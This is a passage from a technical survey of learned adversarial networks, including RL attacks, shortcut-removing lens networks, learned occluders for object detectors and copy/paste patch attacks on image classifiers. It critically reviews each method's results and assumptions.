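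More recently, *GENADA* compared learned attacks with a ten-step version of FGSM on three small datasets, with three classifiers for each. It tested a one-step challenger and an iterative one that runs several times, changing the series a little each time. The better of the two had a higher fooling rate than ten-step FGSM in three of the nine cases and a lower one in six. These figures are the best over all the challenger architectures tried, which favours the learned attack. In one of the three cases where the learned attack did better, the iterative challenger fooled the classifier 67.4% of the time, compared with 36.1% for single-step FGSM and 11.3% for the ten-step version. Since ten steps did worse than one, the gradient was probably a poor guide there. On these small problems, learned attacks look competitive but not stronger overall.

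### Learning without the classifier's gradients

All the methods described so far need the target's gradients, at least during training. When those gradients are unavailable, or available only briefly, a challenger needs another source of feedback.

A challenger can learn by copying a per-input attack. In a second version of its method, *GENADA* runs the ten-step attack once over the training data, stores the perturbations and trains the challenger to reproduce them, with the squared difference as its loss. After that run, the method no longer needs the classifier. According to the paper, a perfect copy has the same fooling rate as the original attack and can't exceed it. Imperfect copies evidently can do better, since one of the architectures beat the original attack in two cases. But where the stored perturbations for similar inputs conflict, squared error pushes the challenger towards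 their average, which may be close to no change. Because the challenger learns from another attack's output, it learns only indirectly what the classifier depends on.

Another option is to train a surrogate on the target's answers. Xiao and colleagues got better results by updating the surrogate and the challenger alternately while continuing to query the target about the challenger's newest images. This raised the success rate against the Wide ResNet to 81.8%, from 13.3% with a surrogate trained only once.

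Reinforcement learning needs neither stored attacks nor a surrogate. The challenger becomes an agent that tries actions and receives a reward computed from the classifier's answers. Baluja and Fischer suggested this in 2017, with an algorithm called REINFORCE, which rests on an identity:

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\phi}[r(a)] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\phi}\big[r(a)\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a)\big]$$

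Here $\pi_\phi(a)$ is the probability that the agent picks action $a$, and $r(a)$ is the reward that follows. The right-hand side contains the gradient of the agent's own probabilities but only the value of the reward. The agent can therefore estimate the whole expression by trying actions, then make each one more likely in proportion to its reward. This also works when the actions are discrete, such as flipping a bit. The drawback is that each query gives only one number, whereas one backward pass through an image classifier gives a direction for every pixel, so the method works best with small sets of actions.

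*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (Ikeda, 2025) used reinforcement learning to test a classifier for quantum error correction. A quantum computer repeatedly checks its memory for errors. The pattern of results, called the syndrome, gives clues about which errors have occurred. A decoder is a classifier that reads the syndrome and predicts whether the stored information has been corrupted. Ikeda's decoder was a neural network trained on 50,000 experimental runs published by Google Quantum AI. Each syndrome had eight bits, from four locations in two rounds of measurement.

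An episode starts with a syndrome that the decoder correctly classifies as "no error". The agent flips one bit at a time, and its reward is the rise in the predicted probability of an error. The episode ends when that probability passes 0.5 or the agent runs out of steps. Ignoring discounting, the rewards in an episode add up to the total rise. After 4,000 episodes, the agent succeeded on 91.2% of 9,206 test syndromes, with an average of 1.02 flips. Its most frequent successful move by far was to flip the last-round bit at location 0, and Ikeda suggests that the decoder gives too much weight to the final measurement.

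The agent clearly learned something reusable, but it wasn't needed here, because eight bits allow only 256 syndromes and a tester could have run them all through the decoder. The paper also doesn't explain why its map of successful flips shows 36,610 successes at that one bit, about four times the number of test syndromes.

A more serious problem is that flipping a bit may change the right answer. The altered syndrome is one of the same 256 patterns, and it may be one that tends to accompany an error. Some of the agent's successes may therefore be cases where the decoder responded sensibly to a different syndrome. The decoder's training made such cases more likely. Because errors occurred in only 3,970 of the 50,000 runs, the training loss weighted them about 11.6 times as heavily. A decoder that minimized this loss perfectly would output more than 0.5 whenever the real chance of an error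 was above about 8%.

The focus on location 0 is doubtful as well. As Ikeda describes the decoder, it connects all four locations to each other, treats them alike and averages over them at the end. Renumbering the locations would then not change its answer, and a last-round flip at any of the four would have the same effect on a blank syndrome. Either the decoder had some information about position that the paper leaves out, or the preference for location 0 came from the agent. Once an agent has found an action that works, training gives it little incentive to try equally good ones, so the action it uses most may not be the classifier's only weak point. The emphasis on the last round doesn't have this problem, because the decoder can tell the two rounds apart.

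Some attacks use reinforcement learning without producing a challenger in this sense. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) train a new agent for each image and stop as soon as it fools the classifier. The agent consists of an average and a spread for each of 3,072 values, from which it samples perturbations, and it never receives the image as input. A tiny network, the critic, learns to predict the reward of a perturbation, which lets the agent make 120 updates for every query to the classifier.

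This saved queries against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the method needed an average of 107 per image, compared with 147 for Square Attack, a well-known random search. On ImageNet the results were mixed. Against a vision transformer, the method's median query count was lower than Square Attack's (79 against 102), but its average was higher (311 against 204).

Krone and colleagues train a new agent for each image, whereas earlier agents were trained once and then attacked many images. They argue that a black-box attack should treat each image independently. That makes sense for an attacker who has only a few images to alter and must limit queries. For someone studying a classifier, it means that nothing one agent learns is available to the next, even after the roughly one million queries the experiment used on 9,498 CIFAR-10 images.

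## Lens networks that remove the features a classifier relies on

A lens is a small challenger network, like the one that learned to hide watermarks, and it edits each image before the image enters another network. The same lens edits every image in a dataset, so a researcher can subtract its output from its input for thousands of images and look for a pattern in what it removed.

Minderer and colleagues built their lens network for self-supervised learning, where a network trains on labels that a computer generates automatically, such as the rotation angle in the watermark case. Predicting these labels is called a pretext task, and its only purpose is to teach the network useful features. Researchers had usually dealt with shortcuts by noticing them and designing preprocessing to counter them, which can be hard. When Doersch and colleagues introduced one of these tasks in 2015, they were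 surprised to find that their network was using the faint colour fringes that camera lenses leave at edges.

### The repair network that came first

An earlier method trained a network to hide shortcuts, though only for one pretext task. Jenni and Favaro (2018), in *Self-Supervised Feature Learning by Learning to Spot Artifacts*, trained a discriminator to tell intact photographs from damaged ones. To damage a photograph, they encoded it as an 8 by 8 grid of features, each covering a patch 18 pixels wide, dropped about half of the grid cells at random and decoded the rest. Decoding alone leaves obvious local traces, which a discriminator can detect without learning to recognize objects such as animals or cars. They therefore trained a repair network against the discriminator to fill in the gaps. They wanted the result to look right in any small area but wrong as a whole, so they used a mask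 to confine the repairs to the dropped cells.

They then reused the discriminator's features to classify STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was 79.94% with the repair network and 54.74% without it, so hiding the traces raised accuracy by about 25 points. The mask mattered much less than their reasoning would suggest, since accuracy was still 79.66% when repairs could spread over the whole image. Because the decoder leaves a trace in everything it produces, they also passed the intact photographs through the decoder used for the damaged ones. Without this step, accuracy fell to 74.99%.

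### The lens and its loss

Minderer and colleagues describe their lens as a generalization of the repair network to any pretext task. Write $G_\phi$ for the lens and $\theta$ for the parameters of the network behind it, the feature extractor. The lens minimizes

$$\sum_i \Big[-L(\theta, G_\phi(x_i), y_i) + \lambda\,\lVert x_i - G_\phi(x_i)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

The first term rewards the lens for raising the extractor's loss on the pretext task. The second penalizes the squared change to the pixels, with weight $\lambda$. For tasks with a fixed list of answers, a variant pushes the extractor towards the answer to which it currently assigns the lowest probability.

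In each training step, the lens alters the photograph, and the extractor receives both the original and the altered version. The extractor updates its parameters to lower its loss on both, while the lens updates its own parameters to raise the extractor's loss on the altered version.

Feeding in the raw version keeps the extractor used to ordinary photographs. Because a hidden feature may still be useful later, the researchers also computed the finished extractor's features twice for each new task, from the raw image and from the altered one, and joined the two lists. A lens that hides a dog's eyes therefore doesn't cost the next task any information about eyes. (One of their tasks, Exemplar, had to train without raw images because of memory limits.)

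The lens is a U-Net with a 14 by 14 grid at its narrowest point, where a single 3-by-3 filter covers 48 by 48 pixels of the original photograph. It adds its output to the photograph, so a lens with all its weights at zero returns the photograph unchanged. Baluja and Fischer's redrawing networks tended to alter pixels around edges partly because they couldn't reproduce edges. A lens doesn't have to reproduce the photograph, so the location of its edits is better evidence about the classifier.

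The method assumes that the features a network exploits first are also the ones an adversary can most easily remove. This is plausible, since both networks learn from gradients of the same loss, but a feature can have one property without the other. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) summarizes a 2024 theory in which a network's choice of feature depends on how well the feature predicts the label and how easy it is to extract, and the network can choose an easy feature over a more predictive one. Neither factor measures how hard the feature is to remove from the pixels, so a cue could be very easy to extract and still hard to erase.

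### Planted shortcuts

Minderer and colleagues first tested the assumption on CIFAR-10 images with shortcuts they had added. One was a small arrow near a corner. The other imitated a camera's colour fringes by shifting the colour channels against each other, which leaves directional traces all over the image. Either cue reveals how far an image has been rotated. The researchers trained extractors on the rotation task, froze them, and then trained a simple classifier on their features to identify which of ten kinds of object each image showed.

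Accuracy was 81.8% on clean data. With the arrow, it fell to 17.8%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing, and adding the lens raised it to 76.8%. With the colour shift, the lens raised accuracy from 19.3% to 73.5%. The lens recovered 92% of the accuracy lost to the arrow and 87% of that lost to the colour shift, and its output images show that it had removed the planted cues.

This is good evidence that the mechanism works on obvious shortcuts. It is weaker evidence for subtler ones, because the researchers chose cues that solve the whole task and can be erased with little change to the image. The colour shift affected the whole image, but removing it still required little change, probably because neighbouring pixels in smooth areas are nearly the same, so sliding one channel sideways barely alters them.

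### Results on photographs

The main experiments used ImageNet and four pretext tasks:

- **Rotation:** name the angle by which the photograph has turned.
- **Exemplar:** give similar features to eight altered copies of the same photograph, and different features to other photographs.
- **Relative patch location:** say where one patch lies in relation to its neighbour, for example below it or to its upper left.
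- **Jigsaw:** name the order of nine shuffled patches.

The comparison was with extractors trained on FGSM examples. The figures below are the accuracies of a simple classifier trained on the frozen features, first for ImageNet's classes and then for Places205, a dataset of 205 kinds of scene.

| Test | Training | Rotation | Exemplar | Patch location | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Plain | 46.6% | 43.7% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
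| ImageNet | FGSM | 48.1% | 44.6% | 41.9% | 39.3% |
| ImageNet | Lens | 48.6% | 46.1% | 42.1% | 40.9% |
| Places205 | Plain | 39.2% | 41.2% | 41.1% | 39.0% |
| Places205 | FGSM | 39.8% | 39.9% | 41.6% | 38.8% |
| Places205 | Lens | 40.6% | 42.4% | 42.4% | 40.9% |

The lens beat plain training in all eight comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.7 points. It also beat FGSM every time, though by only 0.2 points for patch location on ImageNet. On Places205, FGSM gained almost nothing on average, while the lens gained about 1.5 points. The researchers take this to mean that the lens attacks more general features.

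Part of the lens's advantage over FGSM may come from its extra features. A network trained with a lens contributed features from two versions of each image, while networks trained without one contributed two identical copies to keep the lists equally long. When the researchers used only the features from altered images, the lens's gain over plain training on ImageNet was 1.06 points for Rotation and 1.63 for patch location, both slightly below FGSM's gains in the main comparison. They report no FGSM result without the doubled features, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from better training. They also left out PGD because it required too much computation, so they compared the lens only with the weakest of the standard attacks.

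### What the difference images revealed

The edits depended heavily on the pretext task. For Rotation, the lens mostly altered the heads and feet of animals and concealed text and watermarks. The squared change, averaged over 1,280 test images, was high in the centre, where the animals tend to be, and in the corners, where logos often sit. For Exemplar, the lens shifted the colour of the whole picture, which suggests that the extractor was matching copies by their average or dominant colour.

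Colour mattered in both patch tasks, but in different ways. In Relative patch location, the lens mainly altered colour fringes at high-contrast edges, the same cue that had surprised Doersch and colleagues. In Jigsaw, it made diffuse colour changes towards the borders, so the extractor had probably been matching colours across neighbouring patches. Researchers had used much the same colour preprocessing for both tasks without knowing that it helped for different reasons.

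An experiment supports these readings, in addition to visual inspection. If the lens removes a colour cue, preprocessing that removes colour should become unnecessary. Minderer and colleagues turned off random colour removal in the three tasks that used it, and in each one the lens at least made up for the lost performance. With Exemplar, the lens did better without the preprocessing than with it.

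To compare datasets, they also trained one lens and extractor on ImageNet and another pair on a million frames from YouTube videos, both with Rotation. They then ranked photographs by how much more one lens changed them than the other. The six images that the ImageNet lens changed most by comparison all contained dogs, which are overrepresented in ImageNet. The six at the other end mostly had strong horizontal or vertical edges, and the researchers guess that the black bars around many videos had made such edges a useful cue. Six images at each end is a small sample, but the dogs are unlikely to be a coincidence. The YouTube lens also reacted more to overlaid text, probably because many videos have credits.

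### What lowering the price shows

Varying $\lambda$ gives a rough ranking of features. In an example published by Minderer and colleagues, the Rotation lens changed only a dog's eyes and nose at the strongest penalty, $\lambda = 2{,}560$. At $\lambda = 320$, it changed the legs too. They interpret this order as the relative importance of the features to the task.

A linear approximation gives a different interpretation. As in the earlier two-feature example, if $m$ pixels share a feature's total weight $w$ evenly, the lens does best to change each of them by

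$$d = \frac{w}{2\lambda m}$$

An observer notices the edit only when $d$ is large enough to see. As $\lambda$ falls, features therefore become visible in order of $w/m$, the weight per pixel, highest first. If a dog's legs cover eight times as many pixels as its eyes and nose, and the two regions matter equally in total, the legs will appear at one-eighth the $\lambda$. The values 2,560 and 320 differ by exactly this factor, so the sweep could have come out the same way for a network that relied on both regions equally.

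Each value of $\lambda$ also had its own extractor, trained alongside its own lens. If the lens blurred the eyes throughout training, the extractor may have learned to use legs for that reason. To rank the features that one finished classifier relies on, a tester would need to freeze the classifier and train a new lens against it at each value of $\lambda$.

### SimCLR, where the lens didn't raise ImageNet accuracy

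SimCLR, a much stronger self-supervised method, came out while this work was under way. It trains a network to match differently altered views of the same photograph, and it reached 68.9% accuracy on the ImageNet test. Adding the lens lowered its accuracy at every setting of the penalty for changing the image, and the drop was smaller when the lens could change less.

The difference images suggested that the lens had in effect learned two preprocessing steps that SimCLR's designers had already chosen by hand, and that applying them twice was too much. The lens reduced colour saturation and blurred fine detail, and SimCLR's preprocessing already included colour changes and blur. When Minderer and colleagues removed those two steps, adding the lens did improve the results, though not beyond those of the full version.

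The lens also helped on some other tasks. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, SimCLR relied on shape in 28.9% of cases, and the lens raised this to over 40%. The average score on a benchmark of 19 varied vision tasks rose from 48.79 to 51.51. Nearly all of the gain came from specialized images and from tasks about the structure of a scene, where the score rose from 33.82 to 40.17. The score on natural photographs fell by about a point.

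A related failure suggests that making a pretext task harder can harm what a network learns. *AEMIM* (2024) studied networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of images. Adversarial examples that directly targeted the reconstruction loss interfered with learning the original task, so the method uses a different adversarial objective. In both cases, the adversary achieved its training objective without improving the features for their main purpose.

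### A lens for labelled data

Minderer and colleagues left supervised learning, where people provide the labels, for future work. Ahmadian and Lindsten (2023), in *Enhancing Representation Learning with Deep Classifiers in Presence of Shortcut*, used a lens with a supervised classifier whose features were meant for reuse in a second task. On three datasets with shortcuts, they report better performance on the second task, shorter training, or both.

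*Localized Shortcut Removal*, by Müller, Jacobs and colleagues, aims to fix the classifier itself. Its lens has two parts, both U-Nets. An attention network produces a mask $A$ with a value for each pixel, and a replacement network produces new content $R$. The lens combines them as

$$x' = A \odot R + (1-A) \odot x$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Where the mask is 1 the new content replaces the old, and where it is 0 the image stays as it was. The penalty is

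$$P = \max(\rho, \bar{A}) - \rho$$

Here $\bar{A}$ is the average of the mask, and $\rho$ is the share of the image that the lens may change without penalty. The lens minimizes $\lambda P$ minus the classifier's loss. With $\rho$ at 2.5%, it can replace about 26 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image without penalty.

This penalty measures area, so repainting the masked region completely is penalized no more than tinting it faintly. That suits logos and markers better than squared error does. However, the penalty doesn't force edits to be local. If the mask can take fractional values, a value of 0.025 everywhere also averages 2.5%, and it would let the lens move every pixel by up to 6 grey levels out of 255. Standard attacks do a lot of damage with changes of about that size. The published examples show compact edits, so training doesn't seem to have produced changes spread across the whole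 image, but the formula allows them.

Here the classifier also receives the raw image, to dampen a cycle in which it forgets a shortcut once the lens hides it.

The researchers added shortcuts to the training images and tested on clean ones. For CIFAR-10, they used a dot whose colour or, in another version, location revealed the class. For ImageNet, they took two similar classes, goose and pelican, converted the photographs to greyscale and added either a logo or a text watermark across the whole image. Random guessing would score 10% on the CIFAR-10 images and 50% on the goose and pelican images.

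| Images and shortcut | Without lens | With lens | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 75.1% ± 2.4 | 76.7% ± 2.3 | |
| CIFAR-10, colour dot | 28.5% ± 0.9 | 70.5% ± 2.1 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, location dot | 41.9% ± 7.0 | 69.0% ± 3.2 | 82% |
| ImageNet, none | 78.9% ± 1.1 | 76.1% ± 2.8 | |
| ImageNet, logo | 51.9% ± 2.0 | 74.1% ± 9.0 | 82% |
| ImageNet, watermark | 52.4% ± 1.4 | 61.0% ± 5.2 | 32% |

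The edits fit the planted cues well. When the dot's colour indicated the class, the lens recoloured the dot and left it in place. When its location indicated the class, recolouring would not have helped, and the lens painted over the dot with an approximate background. So a difference image can sometimes show both which object the classifier was using and which property of it.

### Whether clean data pay a price

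The results in *Localized Shortcut Removal* don't establish its claim that removing shortcuts preserves performance on clean data. With no shortcut present, accuracy on the bird images fell from 78.9% to 76.1%. The two 95% intervals overlap, but the experiment had only three runs. Treating the runs as independent and combining the intervals gives an effect between a loss of 5.8 points and a gain of 0.2. CIFAR-10 accuracy rose by 1.6 points, which could also be noise. These figures are compatible with no loss of accuracy, but on the bird images a loss of a few points seems more likely.

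There is clearer evidence that too large an allowance hurts accuracy. In the location-dot experiment, the best $\rho$ was about 2.5%, roughly the area of the dot. At much higher values, the lens changed too much of the image and accuracy on clean images fell. The researchers found the best value by measuring accuracy on clean images at each setting. Someone dealing with an unknown shortcut has no clean images and doesn't know how big the shortcut is, so I expect the method to do somewhat worse there than the table suggests.

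### The chest X-rays

The study's only real dataset consisted of chest X-rays labelled healthy, COVID-19 or pneumonia. Many of them have text, markers or medical equipment in the corners. *RoentMod* (2025), which presents an editing tool for chest X-rays, lists markers and devices such as pacemakers and tubes among the well-established causes of shortcut learning, so it was reasonable to suspect that a classifier might rely on them.

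Müller and colleagues report no accuracy for this dataset because they had no X-rays free of shortcuts to test on. Instead, they used Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the regions that contributed most to a classifier's answer. Without the lens, the highlighted regions were mainly in the corners, often on text. With the lens, they shifted towards more relevant areas, including the lungs. The difference images show that the lens erased markers and lettering.

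This supports the claim that the original classifier relied on the corners, but it is much weaker evidence that the new one diagnoses disease. A heat map over the lungs would look the same if the classifier were using exposure or the patient's position. The paper cites earlier findings that classifiers trained on pooled medical data can use positioning and the type of machine. A small lens could not have removed those cues.

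### Why widespread cues escape

Both designs heavily penalize changes to a large part of an image. With squared error, this creates the bias towards compact cues shown in the two-feature example, and Minderer and colleagues encountered it with the Relative patch location task. The lens could replace the random removal of colour, but not a step that standardizes the colours of each patch separately. They suggest that the penalty for full-field colour shifts was too large. The assumption behind the method fails here, because the extractor could easily learn a cue that the lens could not erase without incurring too large a penalty. The penalty doesn't always prevent such changes, however. The Exemplar lens did shift the colours of whole images, presumably because colour was nearly enough to solve that task.

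The area penalty is harsher. Suppose a background fills 70% of a photograph, with $\rho$ at 5% and $\lambda$ at 15, as in the logo experiment. Replacing the background adds a penalty of $15 \times (0.70 - 0.05) = 9.75$. To offset this, the lens would have to push the classifier's probability for the correct label below about 0.006%. The penalty may also explain why the watermark, the most spread-out of the planted cues, was the one the lens mostly failed to remove. Müller and colleagues acknowledge the limit and leave backgrounds and lighting to future work.

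Reducing the penalty on large edits would not solve the problem, because the easiest way to confuse a classifier of geese and pelicans would then be to paint out the bird. Jacobs (2022), in *Generative Dataset Preprocessing for Model Explainability*, the master's thesis behind the method, relies on the penalty and the lens's limited capacity to keep removals "simple and local". The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) identifies a similar assumption in the earlier lens, that good reconstruction leaves the important features alone. Both approaches assume that small features are irrelevant. That is a sensible guess for geese with logos, but a tumour on an X-ray can be small, highly predictive and exactly what the classifier ought to use.

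Some guess about which features are shortcuts is unavoidable. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a result that two causal models can produce the same training data but differ in which feature will stay reliable, so no method can identify shortcuts in general from the training data alone. The paper also discusses the "Whac-a-Mole" effect, in which suppressing one shortcut increases reliance on another. If training images have both a logo and a telltale background, a lens that removes the logo may make the classifier rely more on the background. Neither lens study tested this by planting two such cues together.

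### Related work since 2024

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 seem to train a pixel-editing lens of this kind. The most similar in form is *Time Series Viewmakers for Robust Disruption Prediction* (2024), which trains a network to perturb sensor readings from fusion experiments so that a predictor of plasma disruptions learns patterns that hold across machines. It limits the size of the perturbation with a hard cap instead of a penalty. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* uses something like the attention mask, but an image generator makes the edits, guided by a loss at each generation step.

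Much of the newer work puts the adversary inside the classifier, where it acts on features and pays nothing for pixels. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tests one such method. Two classifiers share the same features, one predicting the disease and the other a confounder, meaning a property that happens to go along with the disease in the data. The combined loss is

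$$L_{\text{disease}} - \lambda\,L_{\text{confounder}}$$

so training favours features from which the confounder is hard to predict. This can work on a cue that fills the whole image, but somebody has to name the cue and label it first. A lens needs no such label.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) makes its own labels instead of collecting them. It leaves each image clean or applies blur, speckle noise or colour jitter, then penalizes features that reveal which treatment the image received. This penalty can act on texture across the whole image, but the researchers still have to guess what the classifier should ignore when they choose the treatments.

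*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) comes closer to the lens's goal of finding shortcuts that no one has identified in advance. It encodes each image as a short list of separate factors and makes the classifier least sensitive to the factors that correlate most strongly with the label, on the hypothesis that these are the shortcuts. This hypothesis has the same weakness as the lens's preference for small edits, because in a dataset without shortcuts, the factor that best predicts the label could well be the one the classifier should use.

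*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025), a text method, trains a separate attacker. In the systems it studies, one network selects part of a text and another, the predictor, classifies the text from that selection alone. The two networks can come to rely on trivial patterns even when the dataset is clean. The attacker learns to make selections that lead the predictor to a randomly chosen wrong label, and the predictor learns to assign equal probability to every label when given those selections. A lens hides the misleading cue so that the network learns to find the right answer without it, whereas this attacker presents the cue alone so that the predictor learns to draw no conclusion from it.

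## Challengers that make changes a person can name

A lens produces a difference image, and a person still has to guess from it what the edit meant. This works when the edit hides a logo, but it mostly fails for the faint perturbations that come from small-budget attacks, because people see only noise or mild texture in them. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau et al., 2021) argues that people learn little from such attacks beyond the fact that the network can be fooled. A list of 150,000 small pixel changes has no short description, so a tester can't use it to predict which other images will fail.

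One remedy is to allow only changes that have names, such as covering part of an object, pasting in another object or altering an attribute like hair colour. A successful attack then suggests a sentence, for example "a traffic light pushes pictures of bees towards the label 'fly'", and anyone can test that sentence on new pictures. Write $x \oplus o$ for picture $x$ with object $o$ pasted in, and $p_t$ for the probability that the classifier gives to label $t$. The sentence then claims that

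$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim s}\big[\,p_t(x \oplus o) - p_t(x \oplus o')\,\big] > 0$$

where $s$ is the class of the original pictures (here bees) and $o'$ is a neutral object of the same size in the same place. The neutral object matters because anything pasted onto a bee hides part of the bee.

Limiting attacks to changes a person can name also affects whether researchers train a challenger. Producing a realistic object or a different hairstyle takes a powerful image generator, and most researchers search a ready-made one for images that degrade the classifier's performance instead of training a challenger. Covering up part of an image is simple enough for a small network to learn.

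### An adversary that learns what to hide

In *A-Fast-RCNN*, Wang, Shrivastava and Gupta (2017) trained a challenger to hide parts of objects so that an object detector would find them hard to recognise. An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a photograph and labels each box. Wang and colleagues reasoned that some occlusions, such as an air conditioner in front of a car, are so rare that even a huge dataset may not include them, and that a challenger could supply them.

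Their challenger works on features computed by the detector, Fast R-CNN, and doesn't see or edit pixels. Fast R-CNN turns each candidate box into a grid of features, which in the smallest version is six cells by six, with 256 values in each cell. The challenger scores every cell, and the method sets all the values in the chosen cells to zero before the detector assigns a label.

In the first of two training stages, the researchers trained the detector alone for 10,000 steps and then froze it. For each object, they slid a small window over the grid, blanked the cells under it and recorded the detector's loss. The challenger learned to predict from the features which window gave the highest loss. At this point it was only a faster way to approximate a small search, since a two-by-two window fits on a six-by-six grid in 25 places.

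In the second stage, both networks trained together. The method blanked about a third of the cells, chosen at random from the higher-scoring half, which allowed more shapes than a square window. Gradients can't pass through random sampling, so Wang and colleagues used an approach inspired by REINFORCE, which needs only the value of a reward. They kept the masks that caused a large drop in the detector's score and trained the challenger to produce more masks like them.

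They measured the effect by how much the detector improved. The score is mean average precision, which rewards a detector for finding objects and labelling them correctly. These results are for the smallest detector on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard test with 20 kinds of object:

| Occlusion during training | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 57.0% |
| Random cells | 57.3% |
| Worst window, found by search | 57.7% |
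| Challenger from the first stage, then frozen | 57.5% |
| Challenger trained jointly with the detector | 58.5% |

A frozen challenger was hardly better than random occlusion, so nearly all the benefit came from letting the challenger adapt. With a larger detector, VGG16, joint training raised the score from 69.1% to 71.0%.

None of these figures measures how far the masks lower a frozen detector's accuracy, which would be more useful for diagnosis. The gains for single classes are not a reliable substitute, because they vary too much between detectors. With VGG16, the scores for bottles and potted plants each rose by 9.0 points, which might suggest that the detector had depended on one part of each object. With the smallest detector, the same classes gained 0.9 and 2.7 points.

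The masks are more informative because they mark a region that a person can name, such as a wheel. The name is approximate, though, because each cell summarizes an area of the photograph that overlaps with its neighbours' areas. Blanking the cell over a wheel therefore leaves some information about the wheel in the neighbouring cells. Setting features to zero also differs from what happens when a real object blocks the view.

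Wang and colleagues also trained a challenger that rotates features. Without a limit, it would have turned objects upside down, so they capped the rotation at 10 degrees. When the challenger output a single angle, that angle was often the largest allowed, so they had it output four, one for each quarter of the feature channels. This deforms the object rather than only tilting it.

Joint training with these challengers introduced a new error. The occluder learned to hide the wheels of bicycles while the label stayed "bicycle", and the retrained detector then labelled a wheelchair as a bicycle. Hiding the wheels removed much of what identifies a bicycle in an image, so the detector learned to label objects as bicycles on too little evidence.

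### Searching a ready-made generator

Casper and colleagues wanted attacks that insert something new and recognisable. They used BigGAN, an existing network that generates photographs of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They kept its parameters fixed and adjusted a perturbation $\delta$ to its internal representation, the intermediate values from which it generates an image. Changing these values tends to produce a different shape or pattern, whereas changing pixels produces noise.

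The simplest version of the attack works like this:

1. Run the generator with $\delta$ added to its intermediate values, which produces a small square patch.
2. Distort the patch at random with blur, noise, rotation and changes of colour and perspective.
3. Paste it at a random place in a random photograph, where it covers one-sixteenth of the area.
4. Compute the classifier's loss for the chosen wrong label $t$, and adjust $\delta$ to lower it.

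Repeating these steps over many photographs gives a universal patch. The procedure searches a ready-made generator without training a network, so it is not a challenger in the strict sense.

Casper and colleagues also wanted the patch to look like something definite other than the target class. For a patch $a$, they added a penalty:

$$R(a) = \lambda_1\,\mathrm{TV}(a) + \lambda_2\,L_{\text{fake}}(a) + \lambda_3\,H(a) - \lambda_4\,L(a, t)$$

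The first term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages fine noise. $L_{\text{fake}}$ is high when BigGAN's discriminator classifies the patch as fake. $H$ is the entropy of a second classifier's output for the patch alone, which is low when that classifier confidently assigns the patch to one class. The last term favours patches that the second classifier does not identify as the target class, but does not specify what they should look like instead.

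Their main target was a ResNet-50, and they compared seven versions of the method, with 250 patches for each. Patches made directly from pixels, without the generator or any of the disguise terms, were the least effective at raising the target label's probability. As a baseline, they pasted in shrunken photographs of the target class, which gave the target label an average probability of 0.0024, barely above the 0.001 that an even spread over 1,000 labels would give. Since a synthetic patch of the same size can change the classifier's answer, the patches must contain either a much stronger form of the features that the classifier uses or features that real members of the class lack.

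The attack still partly worked when printed on paper. The researchers made another 100 patches, printed the ten with the highest average target probability and photographed each next to nine household objects, such as a banana and a backpack. The average probability of the target label was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318, so some combinations worked well and others hardly at all. Attacks were weaker against a classifier they had not been trained on. The researchers trained 64 attacks of each kind against a group of other classifiers and tried them on the ResNet-50, where many failed and the better ones reached average probabilities above 0.1.

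The disguise sometimes failed too. One patch meant to produce the label "pufferfish" looked like a crane, and the classifier labelled it as one at full size. But the crane had a pufferfish's colouring and markings, which Casper and colleagues suspect become more prominent when the patch shrinks. They concede that the patch is arguably not adversarial to the extent that it resembles a pufferfish.

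### The copy/paste test

Even when a patch is recognisable, the classifier may have responded either to the coloured balls that a person notices or to a hidden pattern that the search worked into them. To find out which, Casper and colleagues test the classifier with natural pictures instead of the synthetic patch.

They first generated several patches that make the ResNet-50 classify bees as flies. They left out the disguise terms and relied on the generator and the noise penalty to keep the patches readable. The patches contained coloured circles, so the researchers guessed that the network classifies images with both bee features and colourful balls as "fly". They then pasted a picture of a traffic light, an everyday object with coloured circles, into a photograph of a bee. The classifier gave "bee" a probability of 55% for the original photograph and "fly" a probability of 97% for the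 version with the traffic light.

The traffic light's pixels were not produced by a search, so a hidden pattern is unlikely to explain the effect. Covering the bee also seems unlikely to be the cause, since that would more likely spread the probability over many labels. It is unclear whether the classifier responded to the colours, the circles or the whole object. Pasting in a grey traffic light, or three coloured balls, would help to show which.

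The published examples are best cases. The researchers tried up to ten natural pictures for most attacks, pasted them into 50 photographs of the source class, and displayed the six photographs in which the target label's probability rose most. They reasonably call their evaluation a proof of concept. The examples show that the association exists, but a tester would also want the average rise over all 50 photographs and, for comparison, the same average for a neutral object.

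A stronger argument for the patch search is that it can find associations that an older technique can miss. The older technique generates pictures that strongly activate a single label and looks for odd features in them. Another copy/paste attack made the classifier label Indian elephants as African by adding a blue object. Pictures generated for "African elephant" alone contained no more blue than those for "Indian elephant", and pictures for "fly" had little that resembled a traffic light. Both associations seem to depend on what else is in the photograph, and the patch search can find them because it always works on photographs of the source class.

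Choosing the natural object by eye is slow, and the tester's expectations can influence the choice. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022) automates this step with a method called SNAFUE, which records the target classifier's internal activations for the synthetic patches and for a large collection of natural ones, then picks natural patches whose activations are similar to those of the synthetic patches. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) reports using SNAFUE to recreate, without human help, all nine copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that its researchers knew of from earlier work. Such attacks are much easier between related classes, like bees and flies, than between dissimilar ones. Synthetic patches often work between arbitrary classes, so much of what makes them effective probably has no natural counterpart.

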